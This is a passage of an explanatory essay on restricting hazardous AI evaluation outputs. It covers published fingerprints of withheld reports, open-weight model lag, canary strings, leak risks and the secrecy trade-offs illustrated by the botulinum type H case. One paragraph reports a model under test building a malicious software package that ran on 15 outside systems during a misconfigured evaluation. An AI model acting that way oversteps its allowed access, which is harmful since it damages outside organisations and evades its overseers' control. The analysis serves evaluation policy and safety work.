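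Without the random number, an outsider could guess the note. There are only about 100 plausible thresholds, so they could write out every version, compute all the fingerprints in a fraction of a second and see which one matched. Short corrections such as "Twelve hours, not 48" are just as easy to guess, so evaluators should never publish a fingerprint of one without first adding a long random number to the text.

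Carlini and colleagues at Anthropic acknowledged that leaving out details made some of their claims difficult to verify. They therefore published fingerprints of various software flaws and exploits that they already had but could not yet disclose. They promised to replace each fingerprint with a link to the document itself once disclosure was complete, and no later than 135 days after telling whoever was responsible for the software. One fingerprint stands for a flaw in a program that runs virtual machines, which the post describes in general terms without naming the program.

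By November, Anthropic had a public ledger of 7,349 fingerprints. Each entry at first contains only the fingerprint and a date. Anthropic adds a severity assessment after telling the maintainers about the flaw, and names the software when the disclosure period ends.

When Anthropic publishes a report that matches its fingerprint, readers know that the company did not write the report afterwards to fit events. To know whether the flaw was real or serious, they also need the security firms' reviews or a repair from the maintainers, because a company can publish the fingerprint of any document, regardless of its contents.

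Readers also need a way to confirm the date. The dates in the ledger come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed a fingerprint or first listed it. Anyone who wants independent proof of when a fingerprint appeared needs a copy of the page that they or someone else saved.

Fingerprints can mislead if the publisher reveals only some of the documents. Before a football season, somebody could publish twenty fingerprints, each for a prediction that a different team will win the league, and then reveal only the correct one. Anthropic's ledger makes this trick easier to spot because withdrawn entries stay on the list, marked as withdrawn.

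A company may never be able to publish a dangerous biological answer, but it can show the answer to a reviewer, and publishing fingerprints of the answers can make it harder to cheat in the review. Suppose that ten of the 480 answers in a study are dangerous and the company wants to hide them. If the company chooses which 48 answers the reviewer reads, it can leave those ten out. To prevent this, the company publishes a fingerprint of every answer before the reviewer picks 48 at random. The company then cannot swap a dangerous answer for a harmless one, because the replacement would not match the published fingerprint. The reviewer has about a two in three chance of drawing at least one of the ten, and would have to read about 125 answers to raise that to 95%.

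The reviewer still has to trust that there were only 480 answers. A dishonest company could run the whole test twice and publish fingerprints for only the less harmful set of answers. An outsider who ran the test, or watched the company run it, could rule this out.

Separate fingerprints for each paragraph would also let a company publish the harmless parts of an answer later and prove that they came from the original. But the company has to keep an encrypted copy of every original file, unchanged, for as long as it wants anyone to be able to check the fingerprints. Reformatting a file would change its fingerprint, and a fingerprint can't verify anything once the transcript is deleted.

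## Do these controls work, and what do they cost?

Nobody appears to have published a study that measures whether restricting evaluation outputs reduces misuse. Such a study would be very hard to run. Researchers would have to release some dangerous answers, withhold equally dangerous ones, and see which group led to more attacks. Even if someone were willing to do this, the attacks that evaluators worry about are so rare that both groups would probably lead to none.

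The theory offers limited guidance. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, discuss what makes a published finding more useful to attackers or to defenders, including whether an adequate defence is possible. They conclude that the balance varies between fields. Disclosing a software flaw often favours defenders, but they warn against assuming the same about AI research. *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, a 2023 post in favour of sharing, notes that opponents had mostly not spelled out their arguments.

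The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from how soon outsiders could produce an equally good answer, how restricted material gets out, and what happened when biologists withheld a finding.

### How soon could somebody else get the same answer?

A restriction stops being useful when a wrongdoer can get an equally good answer elsewhere. For an answer from a closed model with its safeguards off, this will often happen when an equally capable open-weight model comes out, because people who run a model on their own computers can remove its safeguards. The delay between the two models is called the open-weight lag.

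Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were on average four months behind the best models in general capability. Its researchers combined many benchmarks into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, they took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind had not been clearly better. They then averaged the gaps between the two dates.

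This method favors the open-weight model. The researchers recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and counted the open model as caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. If they had required its best-estimate score to be higher, the lag would have been six months. A cautious evaluator should plan for four months, since an open model might match the answer by then, but six months is a better guess at when it will.

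Both figures may be too low. Epoch AI notes that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and that companies don't always release their best closed models. *How far behind are open models*, which compares public and private benchmarks, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as the public ones show. If that applied to the four-month estimate, the lag would be nearly eight months.

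Two government bodies have measured how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed models in cyber security. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber*, which covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the second comparison as weaker evidence because it used fewer tests.

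*Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), compared GLM-5.2 with a closed model from February 2026 on cyber tasks and with one from December 2025 overall. By October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind closed models on cyber tasks.

| Who measured it | What they tested | Open-weight lag |
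|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General capability | 4 months, or 6 by the stricter test |
| CAISI, July 2026 | General capability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Cyber | About 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, short tasks | 4 to 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber, long simulated attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

The lag can also change. AISI had measured a cyber gap of six to ten months through most of 2025, so its July figures showed open models catching up. But it warned that these figures did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. A preliminary joint assessment by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) then found that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was significantly behind the newest closed models on cyber tasks. An evaluator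 who restricts an answer today can't know whether open models will match it in four months or in a year.

Leaving an answer out of a paper can be justified even if the answer will stay exclusive for only a short time. If an answer will stay exclusive for five months, publishing it immediately exposes it for all five. If the evaluators instead keep five copies, each with the 1% yearly leak rate from the earlier deletion example, the chance of a leak during those months is about 2%. Nearly all of the 40% risk over ten years comes after the answer stops being exclusive. On these invented figures, evaluators get most of the benefit by not publishing, and expensive security mainly protects against the remaining 2% risk.

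### Why these figures don't carry over to biology

Epoch AI's general index combines many subjects, and a model can be further behind in one than in another. AISI says its cyber results do not support conclusions about other capabilities. The four-month figure that SecureBio cites when discussing biology safeguards also measures general capabilities.

In CAISI's assessment, the gap between GLM-5.2 and two leading closed models, Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, varies widely by test. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics, GLM-5.2 scored 91.4%, close to Opus 4.8 (90.9%) and Mythos Preview (92.9%). On a test of building software exploits, it scored 21.4%, compared with 38.1% for Opus 4.8 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. The similar GPQA Diamond scores don't show that GLM-5.2 has caught up in science, because all three models score too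 highly for the test to separate them well. A harder biology test might reveal a gap.

The lag could be longer in biology than in cyber security. A company can let a model practise on simulated networks and check automatically whether each attempt worked, but it can't do that cheaply with laboratory work. But the lag could be close to zero for help that mostly involves explaining textbooks, because open-weight models already do that well.

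CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 some sensitive biology questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail. But the test measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a detailed wrong answer would have scored well. The results therefore can't show whether GLM-5.2's answers were as good as a closed model's.

Someone could probably use existing data to calculate how far open-weight models lag in biology, since SecureBio's Bio Capabilities Index uses the same method as Epoch AI's general index. But an average would be a poor guide to a single transcript. If an old open-weight model can already write an equally good answer, restricting the transcript does no good, however far behind open models are on average.

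### When anyone can ask the model

A thief who steals a transcript of a public model answering a plain question saves only the cost of asking the model directly, which is usually trivial. AISI calculated that one long run of its simulated network attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model. Most questions need far less computing than such a run.

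An output is worth more if its quality depended on skilled prompting. A clock repairer might spend 40 hours working out a series of questions that leads a public model to diagnose a rare fault. A beginner with the same model couldn't reproduce that in an evening, so a stolen transcript might save them a week of expert work. Most of that value is in the questions, which might also work on other clocks.

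This advantage probably fades as models improve, because a newer model may diagnose the fault from a beginner's clumsy description. Evaluators can test this by giving current public models the plain question without the special prompts. If the answers are just as good, the skill no longer adds anything worth protecting.

### How material gets out

A restriction can also fail when someone with approved access shares the material. In early 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of its first LLaMA model, and within weeks someone had posted them publicly. The leak contained a model, not dangerous evaluation outputs, so it is better evidence about the weakness of application schemes than about the handling of transcripts.

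Nobody knows how often evaluation staff or contractors leak hazardous answers, because organisations may not notice leaks and have little reason to announce the ones they find. Evaluators could detect some leaks by putting a slightly different version of a harmless answer, such as a sourdough recipe, in each grader's folder and searching the web for every version a year later. If one turned up, they would know whose copy had leaked. They would still miss anyone who took the file and kept it private.

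Benchmark writers already use a similar marker called a canary string, a unique piece of text that should not appear anywhere else. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) gives the example of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests with a canary string in every task. A developer can search its training data for the string and remove any document that contains it. If a finished model can produce the string, its training data probably included the test.

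*Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that canary strings work only if the people who train models know about them and act on them. They don't stop a developer who wants the test in its training data. Someone can also copy a document without the string. And a canary doesn't stop a person from reading a dangerous answer, which is usually the greater worry.

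*AgentFairBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents discriminate, uses a canary string to detect leaks of its private questions. The procedure has two stages. It first searches a model's output for an exact copy of the string, ignoring differences in capital letters and spacing. It then searches for near misses, because a model may remember the string imperfectly. To do this, it slides a window of 28 characters, the length of the string, along the output and calculates:

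similarity = 1 − (number of edits needed ÷ length of the longer text)

An edit means changing, adding or removing one character, so a copy with one wrong character has a similarity of 1 − 1/28, or about 0.96.

*AgentFairBench* has the same string in its public files and in every private question. A model that reproduces the string may have learned it from the public files. The string is evidence of a private leak only if the developer never had access to the public files, which is hard to establish for anything on the open web. A separate string for the private questions would remove the ambiguity. Evaluators who want to trace leaks of hazardous material should probably also mark each person's copy differently.

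Models under test can also carry material out. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that one of its models had made a malicious software package during a misconfigured evaluation and that the package had run on 15 outside systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. Rules about which people may open a file don't prevent this, so evaluators also have to limit what the model can reach.

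### Fewer readers, fewer corrections

Restricting access lowers the chance of a leak but also the chance that somebody finds a mistake. The table assumes that each reader has a 1% chance of leaking a file within a year and a 5% chance of spotting an important error in it.

| People with access | Chance of a leak within a year | Chance that someone spots the error |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 10 | 10% | 40% |
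| 50 | 39% | 92% |

These figures are invented, and they treat readers as independent. The balance between the two columns also changes over time. Once public models can write an equally good answer, a leak does little harm, but an undiscovered error can still mislead people. A restriction with no end date therefore still has most of its drawbacks after its benefits are gone.

Anthropic's report on Claude 4 described the Virology Capabilities Test as saturated, meaning that models had scored about as high as the test could measure, because the model had beaten the human experts. In a review of eight companies published by Epoch AI in June 2025, Ho and Berg thought this was probably a mistake, since the highest score at the time was only 43.8%. They could make this argument because the test's creators had published its methods, the experts' scores and the process for checking questions. Nobody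 outside the company could do the same for a private test whose report omitted those details.

These controls also make results harder to replicate. SecureBio evaluated two early versions of GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with some of OpenAI's biological filters off. OpenAI released the model two weeks later. A researcher who doubts one of the results can test the public version, but a different score might come from the filters or from changes to the model. CAISI similarly measured the capabilities of several closed models with safeguards turned off, which ordinary users can't do. Its results for GLM-5.2 are much easier to check, because anyone with powerful enough computers can download that model and rerun the public tests.

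Secrecy can also make a result more reliable. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that CAISI had created. Because the questions were private, Z.ai could not have trained the model on them. But readers can't inspect the questions either, so they have to trust CAISI's result.

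These arrangements give insiders an advantage, even if nobody intends it. People who have read the transcripts know which prompts worked and where the model made mistakes, so they can design the next study better. A university group without access has to repeat the early work on a more heavily guarded model. Its criticisms will also be less specific, and a company can dismiss them by saying the critics haven't seen the evidence. Ho and Berg note that even established outside evaluators may not have access to the newest models before release, partly because companies find it simpler to run the tests themselves.

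### Hiding weak evidence behind a hazard

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is withholding outputs for good reasons or because they are unconvincing. The sourdough company could announce that its model beats professional bakers and that the answers are too sensitive to share. If the bakers were two tired volunteers with five minutes per question, readers would not know that the claim was nearly worthless.

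Ho and Berg found real reports that were hard to interpret for similar reasons. In one of Anthropic's trials, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without help from Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's threshold for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement over people with only the internet. Those people scored 25%, so people using the model would have had to score 125%. No model could have crossed the threshold if scores were capped at 100%, but the threshold might have been sensible if higher scores were possible. Anthropic had not stated the range of possible scores or published the marking scheme, so readers could not tell which was true.

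The marking scheme might have contained hazardous details, but the range of scores is only two numbers. Nothing suggests that Anthropic was hiding a weak result. It had published more about its biological tests than any of the other companies, which gave critics more to question. It described ten evaluations of Claude Opus 4, compared with four in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had not given clear risk thresholds for individual tests.

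As far as Ho and Berg could tell, the other four companies, xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek, had not released any information on whether they had tested their models for biological risks, so outsiders couldn't know whether they had tested in secret or not at all. Some outside evaluators had also published results without naming the models, so those results can't be compared with a company's own.

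Ho and Berg concluded that they could do little more than trust companies' claims. They argued that this is risky because a company that finds a danger may have to add safeguards that slow it down, which could give it an incentive to test or report too little. They still thought Anthropic was largely justified in adding protections to Claude Opus 4, because the available evidence could not rule out a serious risk. Their review is more than a year old, so it is better evidence of what secrecy can conceal than of what these companies report today.

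*Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* draws on the history of the tobacco, drug and chemical industries to list ways a company can obscure risks. It can influence which studies take place, control who sees the results, affect how much people trust the evidence, or avoid acknowledging a risk. Of these tactics, claims that outputs are hazardous could mainly serve as an excuse for controlling who sees the results. This history gives reason to expect that some AI companies will be tempted to use that excuse, but it doesn't show that any particular refusal to share results is dishonest. STREAM's attestations and managed access can help outsiders check whether a refusal is justified, if reviewers also see unimpressive results.

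### The botulinum toxin that seemed to have no antidote

In 2013, scientists reported that bacteria from a baby with botulism made a toxin that existing antitoxins apparently could not neutralise. They called it type H, and it would have been the first new type of botulinum toxin in about four decades. They withheld the toxin's gene sequence because they believed there was no treatment.

Without the sequence, other scientists couldn't compare the gene with those of known toxins. Pellett, Tepp and colleagues (2016) describe the dispute in *Purification and Characterization of Botulinum Neurotoxin FA*. After the first publication, the bacteria went to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the American public health agency. Further genetic analysis indicated that the toxin was a hybrid of known types, and tests found that existing antitoxins could neutralise it. Pellett and colleagues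 then purified the toxin and confirmed that available antitoxins worked.

The reason for the secrecy was that no antitoxin seemed to exist, but the secrecy made it harder for others to discover that one did. It is difficult to say how much delay this caused, because outsiders needed samples of the toxin as well as its sequence to test the antitoxins.

The original concern had some basis, though. Fan, Barash and colleagues (2019) report in *The Novel Clostridial Neurotoxin Produced by Strain IBCA10-7060* that neutralising the new toxin took about 500 times as much of the standard antitoxin as neutralising the common type A1. They warned that a single vial might not be enough for some patients. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a 2018 review, gives a range from 20 to more than 500 times, depending on the antitoxin. Although the claim that no antitoxin worked was wrong, the ordinary dose might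 not always have been enough.

The scientists could probably have avoided much of the delay by sending a sample to a second qualified laboratory before announcing the result. Similarly, when AI evaluators think an answer is uniquely dangerous, they can show it to one outside expert and ask them to look for a reason it isn't, such as an existing defence or an equally good public source.

The parallel is imperfect because few people had access to the bacteria, and nobody could recover the sequence by asking a public model, so withholding it could have remained effective for years. A restriction on an AI model's answer will often expire sooner, which limits both its benefits and its drawbacks.

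### What a delay can buy

Supporters of restrictions can accept that most are temporary and still argue that the delay is worthwhile. AISI describes the lag between closed and open-weight models as preparation time. During those months, defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar capabilities without the safeguards.

This argument is strongest in cyber security, where developers can sometimes fix a flaw within days. Even there, they have to time the release carefully, because publishing a fix can reveal the flaw to attackers before the fix reaches users. Epoch AI reported in late October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks for roughly $1,000 each. Those fixes were public but had not yet reached users.

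Biological defences usually take longer. Even the DNA screening fixes by Microsoft and its partners took ten months, and those only involved software. New medicines take years. In 2019, Fan and colleagues described an antibody combination that they expected to be at least ten times as potent against the new botulinum toxin as the standard antitoxin. It had passed an early safety trial, but it was still only a possible treatment six years after the toxin was first reported. If open-weight models catch up within four to eight months, a restriction on a model's answer will end long before such a defence is ready.

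A delay of a few months could still give defenders enough time to strengthen a model's safeguards, update DNA screening or warn a public health agency. But it helps only if they know about the danger and use the time. Evaluators who restrict an answer should therefore tell someone who can build a defence against it, agree on a date by which that work should be done, and review the restriction then.
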